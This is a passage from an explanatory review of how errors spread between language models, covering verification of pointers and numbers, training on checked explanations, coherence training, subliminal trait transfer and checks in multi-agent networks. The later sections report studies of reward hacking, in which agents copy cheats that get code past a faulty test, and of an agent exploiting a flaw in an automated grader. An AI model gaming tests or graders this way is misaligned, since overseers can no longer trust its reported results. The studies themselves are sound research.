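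The pointer guarantees that the program copied the value from that cell, but not that the model chose the right cell or that the rest of the sentence is true. Suppose a table gives four as the usual number of limbs for tetrapods, and the model writes, "All tetrapods have `tetrapod.usual_limbs` limbs." The value and its source are correct, but the model added "all" itself.

Three of the researchers checked the pointers in 20 basketball reports and judged that more than 99% of them led to the right cell. Searching the table afterwards for matching values found the right cell less than half the time, because the same number can appear in many cells.

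But in a study with 60 participants, visible pointers did not help people find errors, although they made checking about 20% faster. The errors were pointers to wrong cells that held similar values. MIT EECS's *Making it easier to verify an AI model's responses* also warns that a wrong pointer can go unnoticed, and notes that SymGen needs structured data, such as a table.

In *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, Solatorio (2025) adds a check on numbers before the text appears. The model links numbers to records, and a program compares each number with its record under a stated rule. If the record gives 5.7% for economic growth in the Philippines in 2024, "6%" passes only if the rule allows rounding to whole numbers. The program marks numbers that pass and leaves unlinked numbers unmarked. Because it adds the marks separately from the model's text, the model can't fake one by writing "verified".

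This still checks only the number. If a model wrote that *inflation* was 5.7% but linked the number to the growth record, the number would pass. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) proposes a faithfulness score with a similar scope, which is highest when every number in a report comes from a verified tool output.

A system could use pointers for more than numbers. If the record for the tetrapod statement had a field for quantity, the word "most" would have to come from that field, and a program could reject any sentence that left it out.

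### Choosing what to send

The sending side can pass on prose, prose with the formal statements attached, or the formal statements alone.

| Message | What it can express | Work for the receiving model | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose alone | Anything, including doubts and exceptions | Only reading | The text may differ from what the prover checked |
| Prose with formal statements | Anything, but the formal part covers only what the logic can express | Reading, plus comparing the two parts or running a solver | The two parts disagree and the model follows the prose |
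| Formal statements alone | Only what the logic can express | Interpreting the formulas and knowing what each predicate means | The model misreads a formula, or the logic can't express a qualification |

Structured messages between agents are much older than language models. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey et al., 2026) describes two early languages for software agents. KQML, from the early 1990s, labels each message with an action such as "ask" or "tell". Its successor, ACL, has fixed fields for the sender, the receiver and the content. A "tell" message could contain the formula for "all snakes are tetrapods" itself, instead of a summary that might distort it.

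The agents still have to use the same predicates and a logic that can express words such as "most". If the receiving model answers in prose, it has to narrate the formulas itself, which moves the narration gap to that model rather than removing it.

Current technology makes it easier to add formal statements to prose. Sander and colleagues classified nine protocols for agents based on language models, and all those for communication between agents could carry both text and structured data. The protocols only deliver the text and the data, so a separate program has to check that they agree.

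The receiving model may also not use the formal part. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) found that models often did not base their answers on a structured intermediate result they had been given. When they passed that result to a tool that computed the answer, the problem almost disappeared, although some smaller models had difficulty writing a correct request to the tool. This is a good reason to send the formal statements to a solver on the receiving side, not just add them to the prompt.

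For simple statements, a program can write the prose from a fixed template without using a model. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that templates are faithful by construction but need manual work for every new kind of certificate. In the tetrapod example, the message would contain the sentence "Most tetrapods have four limbs" and a record with "most" in its quantity field. A solver using this record could not conclude that snakes have four limbs.

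## Training on explanations that passed, without human labels

A false statement in a prompt affects only the answers a model writes from that prompt. If the model trains on the statement, its parameters change, and the error can appear in any later answer, including explanations it writes for other models.

Training on checked explanations usually follows these steps:

1. A model writes explanations for many questions.
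2. A formal check accepts or rejects each one.
3. The receiving model learns to predict the text of the accepted explanations (*supervised fine-tuning*).
4. Optionally, the receiving model goes through *preference training* on pairs of accepted and rejected explanations.

Preference training gives the model two responses to the same question, with one marked as better. It changes the parameters so that the better response becomes more likely relative to the worse one.

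Nobody has to know the right answers, because the verdict of the check takes the place of a human label.

### Learning from another model's verified reasoning

*VeriCoT*, the step-by-step checker, can also select training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote reasoning for questions from BioASQ and ProofWriter, and the researchers kept the chains that passed both Z3 and the model that judges premises. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, on these chains. To build preference pairs, they took questions whose reasoning had passed and sampled new reasoning until some of it failed.

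Each cell in the table gives the accuracy of all answers, the pass rate and the precision, in percent.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | BioASQ | ProofWriter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4 / 22.8 / 83.1 | 47.5 / 21.8 / 76.7 |
| Randomly chosen reasoning from Claude | 78.5 / 22.9 / 85.7 | 47.3 / 24.6 / 71.4 |
| Reasoning that passed | 79.7 / 22.9 / 85.5 | 51.1 / 23.2 / 81.5 |
| Reasoning that passed, then preference pairs | 79.4 / 26.8 / 83.5 | 51.8 / 27.8 / 82.8 |

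The paper reports an 18% gain in verified reasoning. This is the relative increase in the pass rate after preference training, averaged over the two datasets, or about four percentage points. The figure does not measure accuracy.

Accuracy improved less. Verified reasoning added 1.2 points on BioASQ (about 4 of 340 questions) and 3.8 on ProofWriter (about 15 of 400) compared with random reasoning from Claude. Every correct answer in the ProofWriter test was "true" or "false", so guessing between the two would score about 50%, close to the best result in the table.

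On BioASQ, preference training raised the pass rate without improving the answers. The number of wrong answers that passed the check rose from about 33 to 45 per 1,000 answers. The increase amounts to only about four questions in the actual test, so it may be chance. But an increase would be expected, since the preference pairs reward a model for passing the check, and wrong answers can pass too.

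### A theorem prover instead of human markers

Leang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Theorem Prover as a Judge for Synthetic Data Generation*, generated the questions as well. They gave GPT-4o worked solutions from two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and MATH, and it wrote new questions to match, which nobody had answers to. Two versions of GPT-4o each wrote a solution, and Lean checked both.

Each question first had to pass a back-translation test. GPT-4o translated it into Lean and back into English, and the researchers dropped the question if GPT-4o found that the meaning had changed.

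GPT-4o then translated the solutions so Lean could check them step by step. When Lean couldn't run a translation, GPT-4o received the error message and tried again, up to five times. With these retries, 87% of translations ran, up from 60%.

If Lean verified both solutions to a question, the researchers used them for supervised fine-tuning. If it verified one and refuted the other, the two became a preference pair. If both failed, the researchers discarded the question. This left 2,562 fine-tuning examples and 473 preference pairs, or 3,508 samples counting each pair as two.

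The training helped most of the five small models tested, usually by a few points. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 82.4% to 83.8% on GSM8K and from 53.5% to 57.1% on AQUA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions. Llama-2-7B, an older and weaker model, improved from 10.3% to 16.7% on GSM8K. Mistral-7B gained 5.6 points on one set of arithmetic problems but lost 0.8 on GSM8K.

A breakdown for Llama-3.1-8B shows where the gain came from.

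| Training | Accuracy on GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 82.4 |
| Fine-tuning on rejected solutions | 80.9 |
| Fine-tuning on verified solutions | 81.6 |
| Fine-tuning on all solutions | 82.2 |
| Fine-tuning on all solutions, then preference pairs | 79.6 |
| Fine-tuning on verified solutions, then preference pairs | 83.8 |

Llama did slightly worse after fine-tuning on verified solutions alone than it did without fine-tuning, and less than a point better than after fine-tuning on rejected solutions. It could already solve most problems of this kind, so more correct solutions may have taught it little. It improved only after training on the preference pairs, which contrast a good solution with a bad one.

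Neither study used known answers to decide what to train on, though people had supplied the starting material, existing questions and documents in one study and worked solutions in the other. Both studies then used known answers to test the trained models. Without those answers, nobody would have noticed that fine-tuning on verified solutions alone made Llama worse.

Leang and colleagues also needed a person to measure the check's accuracy. A mathematics graduate solved 54 of the generated problems by hand. Of the 37 solutions that Lean had verified, 5 were wrong, and of the 17 it had rejected, 3 were right. When the language model o1-mini judged solutions without a prover, it also accepted 37, but 12 of those were wrong.

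### What the filter favours

A filter also changes what kind of explanation the receiving model sees. Leang and colleagues lost 28.5% of a sample of 2,000 generated problems to translation difficulties, before Lean could check the reasoning. Longer texts needed more attempts, with those that ran the first time averaging 731 tokens (words or parts of words) and those that needed five attempts averaging 1,343. A filter that allowed only one attempt would therefore have favoured short, simple solutions.

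Cautious wording can be affected in the same way, as in *VeriCoT*'s tax example, where "might be" could not be translated. A chain with such a step could even become the rejected example in a preference pair.

The following example has invented numbers. A model writes 1,000 explanations about animals:

- 450 are correct and use plain rules, such as "All snakes are reptiles". Of these, 80% pass.
- 450 are correct and use qualified statements, such as "Most tetrapods have four limbs". Only 20% pass, because they are hard to translate.
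- 50 contain a one-off mistake, such as a wrong date. The check catches most of these, and 10% pass.
- 50 use the rule that all tetrapods have four limbs. The fact store has no counterexample, so 80% pass, as with any other plain rule.

| Explanation | Written | Passed | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | 450 | 360 | 45% | 73% |
| Correct, qualified | 450 | 90 | 45% | 18% |
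| One-off mistake | 50 | 5 | 5% | 1% |
| False limb rule | 50 | 40 | 5% | 8% |

The overall error rate falls from 10% to 9%, but the limb rule becomes more common. The receiving model also trains on far fewer of the carefully worded examples that might have taught it to write "most".

The errors that pass the filter are also more harmful for training than the ones it removes, because a model is more likely to learn a repeated rule than a one-off mistake.

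### Several rounds of training

A trained model can write the next set of explanations, which then go through the same filter. Let e be the share of explanations that are wrong, and let r and w be the pass rates for right and wrong ones. Suppose that each new model makes errors exactly as often as they appear in its training data. Then each round multiplies the odds of an error by w/r:

eₙ₊₁ / (1 − eₙ₊₁) = (w/r) × eₙ / (1 − eₙ)

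The 54 hand-checked problems give some realistic starting values. Of the 54 solutions, 19 were wrong (35%). Lean accepted 5 of those 19 (w = 0.26) and 32 of the 35 correct ones (r = 0.91).

What happens next depends on why the five errors passed. Lean may have the same chance of catching any error in every round, or the five may share a flaw that Lean never catches, while it always catches the other 14.

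| Share of wrong explanations | Every error equally likely to pass | Same flaw always passes |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 35% | 35% |
| After one round | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| After two rounds | 4.3% | 14.6% |
| After three rounds | 1.3% | 15.7% |

The first round looks the same in both cases. After that, errors nearly disappear in one case and slowly increase in the other, because there flawed explanations now pass the filter slightly more often than correct ones. Measuring the filter once, even with human labels, can't show which will happen.

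The first case is also too optimistic because training introduces new mistakes. If each round also turned 5% of correct explanations into wrong ones, the error rate would level off at about 7%.

### Training on a model's agreement with itself

Some methods do without a fact store and train a model on whichever of its own statements fit together best. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, had Llama-2-7B write claims, then further statements that each claim implied or contradicted. The model estimated how likely each statement was to be true. A program then looked for the most probable set of verdicts that respected all these relations:

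T* = argmax c(T) × ∏ p(tⱼ | rⱼ)

Here rⱼ is a statement, tⱼ is the verdict "true" or "false", and p is the model's probability for that verdict. The factor c(T) is 1 if the whole set of verdicts T is consistent and 0 if not. The model then trained on the statements with their new verdicts.

On CREAK, a set of true and false claims, accuracy rose from 71.7% to 83.5%. Without the consistency step, it reached only 77.5%. The model also contradicted itself less often. When shown two conflicting claims, such as that Zendaya was raised in the US and that she was raised in Scotland, it called both true 19% of the time, down from 34%. Adding data based on 20 human-labelled claims raised accuracy on CREAK to 84.9%, though a gain that small may be due to chance.

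A later method, *internal coherence maximization*, assigns labels to a whole dataset. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, score a set of labels D by

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

where P(D) measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, I(D) counts contradictions between labels, and α sets the balance between them. A search program changes the labels to raise the score, and the model then trains on the result.

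Llama 3 models trained this way did as well as models trained on the true labels in two tests, one about common misconceptions and the other about whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched a version trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code.

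### Why a coherent set of beliefs can be false

These results show that a model often has more accurate information than its first answer suggests, and that looking for agreement can bring it out. But agreement can also spread an error. Suppose a model gives these three statements the following probabilities of being true:

- "All tetrapods have four limbs": 0.8
- "Whales have four limbs", which the model takes to follow from the rule: 0.3
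- "Snakes are tetrapods without limbs", which contradicts the rule: 0.4

If the rule is true, the statement about whales must be true and the one about snakes false. This set of truth values has a probability of 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.144. If the rule is false, the most probable set has all three statements false, with a probability of 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.084. The program therefore chooses the first set, and the model trains on the claim that whales have four limbs, to which it had correctly assigned a probability of only 0.3.

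The result would change if a trusted outside source established that snakes are tetrapods without limbs. The rule would then have to be false, and the program would also reject the claim about whales.

This kind of training can spread falsehoods. Akyürek and colleagues used it to teach the model deliberately false facts, then asked about the consequences. With ten new facts, the model gave the answer that followed from them up to 42% of the time, compared with less than 1% after ordinary fine-tuning on the facts alone. This is useful for updating a model with real news, but the researchers warn that it could also make misinformation more consistent.

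A model's labels can also be consistent with each other while tracking something other than truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several label-free methods on political statements. The prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct, but most methods sorted the statements by political leaning, which was more prominent to the model. Adding labelled examples from an easier task or combining several predictors helped only partly. The tests used models from the Llama 3.1 family, which are now old.

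The model must also start with the right concept. Wen and colleagues built a test in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. Their method did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical version of this limit, in which training succeeds when the model's initial beliefs are close to the process that generated the data. A model that has learned the limb rule starts with a wrong belief about tetrapods, and more agreement won't correct it.

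### Traits that no statement contains

Fact stores and consistency tests examine what a text states, but a model can also pick up a trait from text that has nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. They told a teacher model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. After training on these lists, a copy of the same model chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, as Gisler, He and Qiu recount in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026). The effect also occurred with code and step-by-step mathematics, and it could transmit harmful behaviour.

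No check of content would detect this, because the receiving model might pick up the trait even if every statement in the explanation is true and every step is valid. No false statement passes between the models, so this isn't propagation in the sense used so far. But a trait such as a habit of overstating could lead the receiving model to make false statements later.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued in June that the effect comes from a particular way of fine-tuning. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves a model's original weights W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

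W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The rank r limits how many independent directions the change can take, and α sets its size. Nief and colleagues found that the trait passed on most strongly at intermediate ranks and not at all when they trained every weight. The strength of the effect also depended on the prompt. In one case, the student named wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it named them in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and in 13% with no system prompt.

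In a November reply, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) point out that the earlier comparison used the same learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need a higher one. Once they tuned the rate for each rank, the lowest ranks transmitted the trait most strongly. With 25,800 examples from a teacher that preferred cats, students named cats 87% of the time when trained with a rank-1 adapter and 3% of the time when fully fine-tuned. With 500,000 examples, full fine-tuning also transmitted the preference strongly.

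LoRA therefore makes the transfer easier but isn't necessary. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) likewise reports that fully fine-tuned students of a cat-loving teacher generated more images of cats than the original model did.

The transfer is strongest when teacher and student start from the same model. The two training studies described earlier used teachers and students from different model families, so they are less vulnerable. Training a model repeatedly on its own explanations carries more risk.

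A biased model can also transmit a trait by selecting training data, without writing any of it. In one method that Feng and colleagues tested, a model instructed to love owls selected training pairs from an existing dataset, and the student acquired the preference. A verification filter also selects data. Z3 has no such preferences, but the language models that work with it could have traits that influence which explanations pass. None of these studies tested a verification filter for this effect.

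### Whether rewriting from logic would help

If the wording carries the trait, a system could translate each explanation into formulas, discard the original text and write a new version from the formulas. Nobody appears to have tested this. In the closest experiment, Gisler and colleagues kept the meaning of sentences fixed and changed only the wording.

GPT-4.1 nano, instructed to love a certain animal, wrote paraphrases of 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects. A second model discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning. Another copy of GPT-4.1 nano then trained on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. A control copy trained on paraphrases from a model without the instruction.

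The student's preference for dolphins was 19 percentage points higher than the control's, and its preference for eagles was 11 points higher. The effect was only 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 18 points even when the dolphin-loving model paraphrased insults such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies". *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) repeated the basic result with paraphrased text, a different model and a preference for tigers.

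In these experiments the biased model did the rewriting, and keeping the meaning fixed was not enough to remove the trace of its trait when it also chose the words. A fixed template would leave it no words to choose, but a language model with the same trait could put the trace back even if it saw only the formulas.

Even with a template, the sending model would still make some choices, such as which facts to mention, in what order, and under what predicate names. Kim and Choi (2026), in *The Balloon Effect*, found that when they banned the symbols that carried a trait, the trait moved to other parts of the output. They could stop it by intervening inside the model, but a system that receives only text can't do that.

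To separate these possibilities, an experiment could have a biased and a neutral teacher, both copies of the same model, explain the same questions. A program would put the formulas in a standard order, use a fixed list of predicates and generate the sentences from templates. If students of the two teachers still differed, the trace would have to be in which facts the teachers chose or which explanations passed.

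*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that rewording the prompts in the training data often failed to prevent the transfer of traits. A modified procedure called liminal training reduced the transfer, including in step-by-step reasoning, and kept much of the intended improvement in mathematics. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) notes that earlier prevention methods require someone to know which trait to look for.

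Looking at the whole dataset may help with that. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) examined ordinary answers from biased models, after a filter had removed open references to the subject of the bias. Comparing the average meaning of all the answers with the average for a clean model's answers usually revealed a term related to the bias, although single answers did not. The test was fairly easy, since each dataset came entirely from a biased model and had only one bias. The method also worked best with a clean version of the teacher, which may not exist if the trait arose by accident.

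## Placing checks where many models exchange claims

A model that receives messages often sends its own. In a team of software agents, one agent can receive the same false statement from several others, and each repetition is another chance for the agent to accept it. The best place for a check therefore depends on which agents read whose messages and on how many errors the check catches.

### A model of spread

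Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, describe the spread of a false claim much as epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease. The agents form a directed graph, with an arrow from each agent to every agent that reads its messages. An *adjacency matrix*, A, records the arrows. Its entry aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i reads agent j, and 0 if not. The model has three other quantities:

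- sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i holds the false claim in round t.
- β is the probability that one message containing the claim leads its reader to adopt it.
- δ is the probability that an agent holding the claim drops it in a given round.

From one round to the next, the probability changes as follows:

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β aᵢⱼ sⱼ(t))]

The first term covers agents that already held the claim and kept it, and the second covers agents that newly adopted it. The product is the chance that no message has an effect, so one minus the product is the chance that at least one does. If β is 0.37, an agent adopts the claim 37% of the time after one false message and 84% of the time after four.

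While few agents hold the claim, its spread multiplies by about 1 − δ + βρ(A) per round. It therefore grows if

βρ(A) > δ

Here ρ(A) is the *spectral radius* of the matrix, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. It measures how fast the number of routes through the network grows with each extra step. If five agents all read one another, each message has four readers, so the number of routes quadruples with each step and ρ(A) is 4.

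To estimate β and δ, Xie and colleagues had five agents exchange messages for five rounds, 20 times for each network shape. They planted a random codeword and counted an agent as affected if its output contained that exact codeword. The values of ρ in the table follow from the network shapes.

| Network | β | δ | ρ | βρ | Agents affected at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star (a hub and four workers) | 0.67 | 0.000 | 2 | 1.34 | 100% |
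| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 92% |
| Chain with some two-way links | 0.85 | 0.020 | 0 to 1.7, depending on the links | 0 to 1.5 | 82% |
| All agents read one another | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 1.48 | 98% |

A codeword is neither true nor false, so these figures measure how readily agents copy text rather than accept a claim. Agents also have no reason to correct a codeword, which may be why δ is so low. In a separate test, the researchers put a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in one agent's instructions. The error reached every agent in five of six widely used agent frameworks, even though some of the teams included a reviewer.

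### How good a check would have to be

The following calculation is not from the paper. Take the five agents that all read one another, with β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. Suppose a check stops a fraction c of the false messages, which lowers β to 0.37 × (1 − c). Early growth ends only if

0.37 × (1 − c) × 4 < 0.025

so c has to be above about 98%. For comparison, *VeriCoT* held back 89% of wrong answers on ProofWriter and 79% on BioASQ.

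A weaker check still slows the spread. If one agent starts with the claim, each of the other four has about a 97% chance of holding it after five rounds without a check. With c at 90%, the chance is about 19%. That reduction may be enough for a short task, but the claim continues to spread if the agents keep working together.

The calculation assumes that the check is equally likely to catch every false message. But as with repeated rounds of training, an error that passes once may pass every time. If the fact store has no entry on the limbs of snakes or whales, c is 0 for the limb rule, so the rule spreads as if there were no check.

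The condition therefore applies to each error separately. An average catch rate of 99% could mean that checks stop 99 errors in 100 but the remaining one spreads to every model. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), after one agent in a DeepMind simulation found a flaw in the automated grader, the group "solved" all 34 remaining problems within 27 minutes.

The growth condition is of little use for a one-way chain. No message returns to an earlier agent, so ρ is 0 and βρ can't exceed δ, however high β is. But an error can still get from the first agent to the fifth in a single pass if it survives four steps. With β = 0.92, the probability of that is 0.92⁴, or about 72%.

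Checks along a chain are very effective if they miss errors independently of each other. If each check stops a random half of the false messages, the chance that a false message reaches the fifth agent falls to 0.46⁴, or 4.5%. If every check misses the same half, the average chance is 36%.

### When errors fade

Groups of agents don't always make errors worse. In *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026), two or three models took turns answering questions on subjects such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each model saw the question and all earlier answers. In the chains of three, a score for unsupported claims (from 0 to 1) fell from 0.422 for the first model to 0.272 for the last.

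The researchers also followed individual claims from one answer to the next. The next model corrected 35.2% of them, weakened 19.4%, deleted 11.4%, left 21.3% as unsupported as before and made 7.3% worse. Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 along the chain, partly because the later models also removed or distorted true claims.

Some of the improvement comes from the choice of models. The scores by model and by position are identical, so GPT-5.3 seems to have written first and LLaMA-3-70B third in every run behind those scores. But the researchers also tried other orders. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it wrote first and 0.33 to 0.34 when it wrote last, so it made fewer unsupported claims after reading other models' answers.

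In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Jamshidi (2026) found that errors can fade or grow. Six agents answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds. In ordinary runs, the share of unsupported claims fell to 0.94 times its starting level, although another table in the paper gives 1.00. The share rose to 1.28 times its starting level when one agent planted false claims, and to 1.45 times when the verifier was biased towards accepting them.

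Under these harder conditions, errors grew least in a ring, where each agent has few neighbours, and most in a network with a few highly connected hubs. Jamshidi also tested a defence that verifies claims, reduces the influence of agents that make many errors and switches off the worst ones. The defence lowered the share of unsupported claims from 11.8% to 7.2%. When 30% of the verifier's verdicts were wrong at random, the share was 11.9%, so the defence no longer helped.

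The results probably differ partly because δ depends on the error. Models can correct a mistake about photosynthesis from what they have learned, but they can't tell that a notice about a data source is out of date. As a rough illustration, suppose agents that all read one another dropped a false claim 35% of the time in each round. With β still at 0.37, a check would need to stop only about 76% of the false messages to end early growth. The limb rule is probably closer to the outdated notice, because many models may accept it and few would correct it.

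### Tracking the ancestry of claims

Xie and colleagues' remedy is a program that sits between the agents and leaves the network unchanged. It keeps a *lineage graph*, a record of each claim, its source, and the other claims that support or contradict it. Each message goes through four steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini splits the message into single claims.
2. A small language model compares each claim with those already confirmed. It marks the claim green if it follows from them, red if it contradicts them and yellow if it does neither.
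3. The system deals with yellow claims according to its setting. The fastest setting forwards them with a tag. The balanced setting looks up those from influential agents, such as ones that combine other agents' work, and the strict setting looks up all of them. The lookup uses a knowledge base and GPT-4o-mini.
4. If any claim is red, the system returns the message to its sender with the conflicting evidence and asks for a rewrite. After a limited number of attempts, it removes the red claims and forwards the rest.

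Suppose one agent writes that all tetrapods have four limbs, and another concludes from this that snakes have four limbs. If a later check refutes the rule, the record shows that the claim about snakes depended on it.

The researchers tested the system by planting one false claim in each run and checking whether it reached the final result. They compared it with self-review, in which each agent rechecks its own message, and with AGrail, a program that screens whole messages for safety.

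| Method | Kept the false claim out | Also gave a usable result | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Screening whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Claim tracking, fastest | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Claim tracking, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Claim tracking, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

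The paper reports that the planted claim was kept out in at least 89% of runs, but 89% is the average for the fastest setting. With one combination of framework and wording, that setting kept the claim out only 58% of the time. The setting doesn't look up uncertain claims, so its success presumably depends on the planted claims contradicting something already confirmed. A new error that contradicts nothing confirmed would be tagged but still go through.

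The strict setting uses roughly eight times as many tokens and takes roughly five times as long as runs with no defence, which used about 7,400 tokens and took 41 seconds.

The system also slows growth without necessarily ending it. Among agents that all read one another, the strict setting lowered the estimate of β from 0.26 to 0.05. The condition for growth still held because the estimate of δ was close to zero, but the early growth rate fell from 68% to 15% per round. At the end of these short runs, 8% of agents held the claim, compared with 76% without the system.

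The remedy is only partly symbolic and uses no theorem prover. A program keeps the record, applies the colour rules and blocks messages, but the claims remain English sentences, which language models split, compare and help to look up.

In one test, the comparison model wrongly marked green 2.3% of the claims that didn't follow from the evidence, while GPT-4o-mini did so for 20.5%. Judging by the percentages, the test had only about 50 claims. Such mistakes can do lasting damage because a green claim joins the confirmed set, and the system may then reject true claims that contradict it.

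A more symbolic version could store a formula with each claim and use a prover to decide which claims follow from others. If the limb rule turned out to be false, a program could find every conclusion whose proof used the rule and check whether that conclusion has another proof.

### At the sender, in transit or at the receiver

Self-review is the simplest check at the sender, but in the tests by Xie and colleagues it missed most of the planted claims. A model that has adopted a claim often approves it again. A prover with an independent fact store doesn't have this weakness.

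The sender has the full reasoning and the documents behind it, which may not be in the message. A check at the sender also runs only once, however many agents read the message. But the receiver has to trust that the check took place. *PCM* (2026) points out that a digital signature doesn't solve this, because it proves only who sent the message, and the sender's claims are the ones in doubt.

Checking messages in transit makes the check harder for agents to avoid and lets it compare claims from the whole team. Screening entire messages left few usable results because the program replaced suspicious messages with a placeholder. Splitting messages into individual claims mostly avoided this problem. But if every message goes through one program with one fact store, gaps in that store affect the whole network.

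A check at the receiver can use a different fact store and focus on the claims that matter for the receiver's task. It can also catch changes made after an earlier check, such as the word "most" being dropped from a summary. Receivers are less likely to miss the same errors if their fact stores come from different sources. However, if five agents all read one another, checking at the receiver takes 20 checks per round, while checking at the sender takes five.

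Checking a formal proof is usually much faster than finding one, so the sender could attach a proof to a claim, and each receiver could check the steps and compare the premises with its own facts. *PCM* takes a similar approach to requests between agents, such as refund requests. A service outside the agent's control signs the records of what the agent did, and the receiver rechecks the whole chain.

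*Signed but Not Safe* (2026) adds a check after the receiver has acted on a message. A program tests the requirements when they arrive and then tests whether the final decision meets them. Both tests take microseconds. For explanations, a second test could compare the receiving model's answer with the statements that passed the first.

When agents share a file or a memory, the most important place to check claims is where they enter it. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) describes how one wrongly admitted fact can keep affecting later answers. Its system checks whether the source text supports each new fact. Filtering for relevance doesn't help, since a false graduation date is as relevant as the correct one.

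If there isn't enough money or time to check everything in a star network, checks should start at the hub. Xie and colleagues found that an error planted at the hub reached every agent, while one planted at a worker reached only 10% to 16% of them. Their balanced setting, which concentrates on influential agents, kept out almost as many false claims as the strict setting did and used about half as many tokens.

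### Withholding failed claims or marking them

A system can withhold a claim that fails a check or pass it on with a warning. Warning labels did little in tests by Gong and colleagues. Xie and colleagues found that detection without blocking barely helped either, keeping the false claim out of the final result in 3% of runs, compared with 2% with no defence.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents copy work that a check has visibly rejected. The experiments were about conduct rather than facts. Agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass, and their instructions forbade cheating. They could read a shared record of their teammates' code. Most of the experiments used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

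When the record contained only honest work, 4% of agents cheated, compared with 94% after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats and the record showed its verdicts, but 59 of the 172 agents that read the record still cheated. A line stating that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

The danger may be smaller for false claims than these results suggest, because a cheat gets code past a test that honest code fails, while repeating a rejected claim about snakes brings no such reward. Models also differ in how they respond to cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

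Vaid did not test whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the copying, but one result suggests it might help. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

The experiments also show that agents were more likely to copy a cheat when it had been wrongly approved. After an honest teammate posted a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one marked as accepted in the record. If the same applies to facts, a false claim marked "verified" could spread faster than it would with no check.

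Withholding every claim that fails a check would also remove many correct ones. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes a more selective approach for negotiating agents. A program returns a message to its sender if it breaks a firm rule, and forwards it with a note if it is only suspicious.

A system for explanations could withhold claims that contradict the fact store and forward unsettled claims along with their assumptions. It could keep the rejected text in a log that the agents can't read. Returning a claim for revision needs more care, since the revision can introduce a false premise.

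Labels are more useful for preventing a claim from changing as agents restate it. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) passed claims through five agents, each of which summarised the claim for the next. The evidence from Wikipedia neither supported nor contradicted these claims. With plain text, 63% of the final versions kept the original meaning when the same model filled all five positions, compared with 31% when five different models took turns.

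In the single-model chains, 97% of claims kept their meaning when agents passed each one along in a structured record with its source and level of support. Part of the gain may come from the format, since a separate field for the claim makes it easy to copy. But such a record would preserve a false claim just as well, since it has nothing to block one. The agents also failed to reproduce the record correctly in 6% to 16% of outputs at each stage. A system could avoid these failures by having a program carry the record instead.
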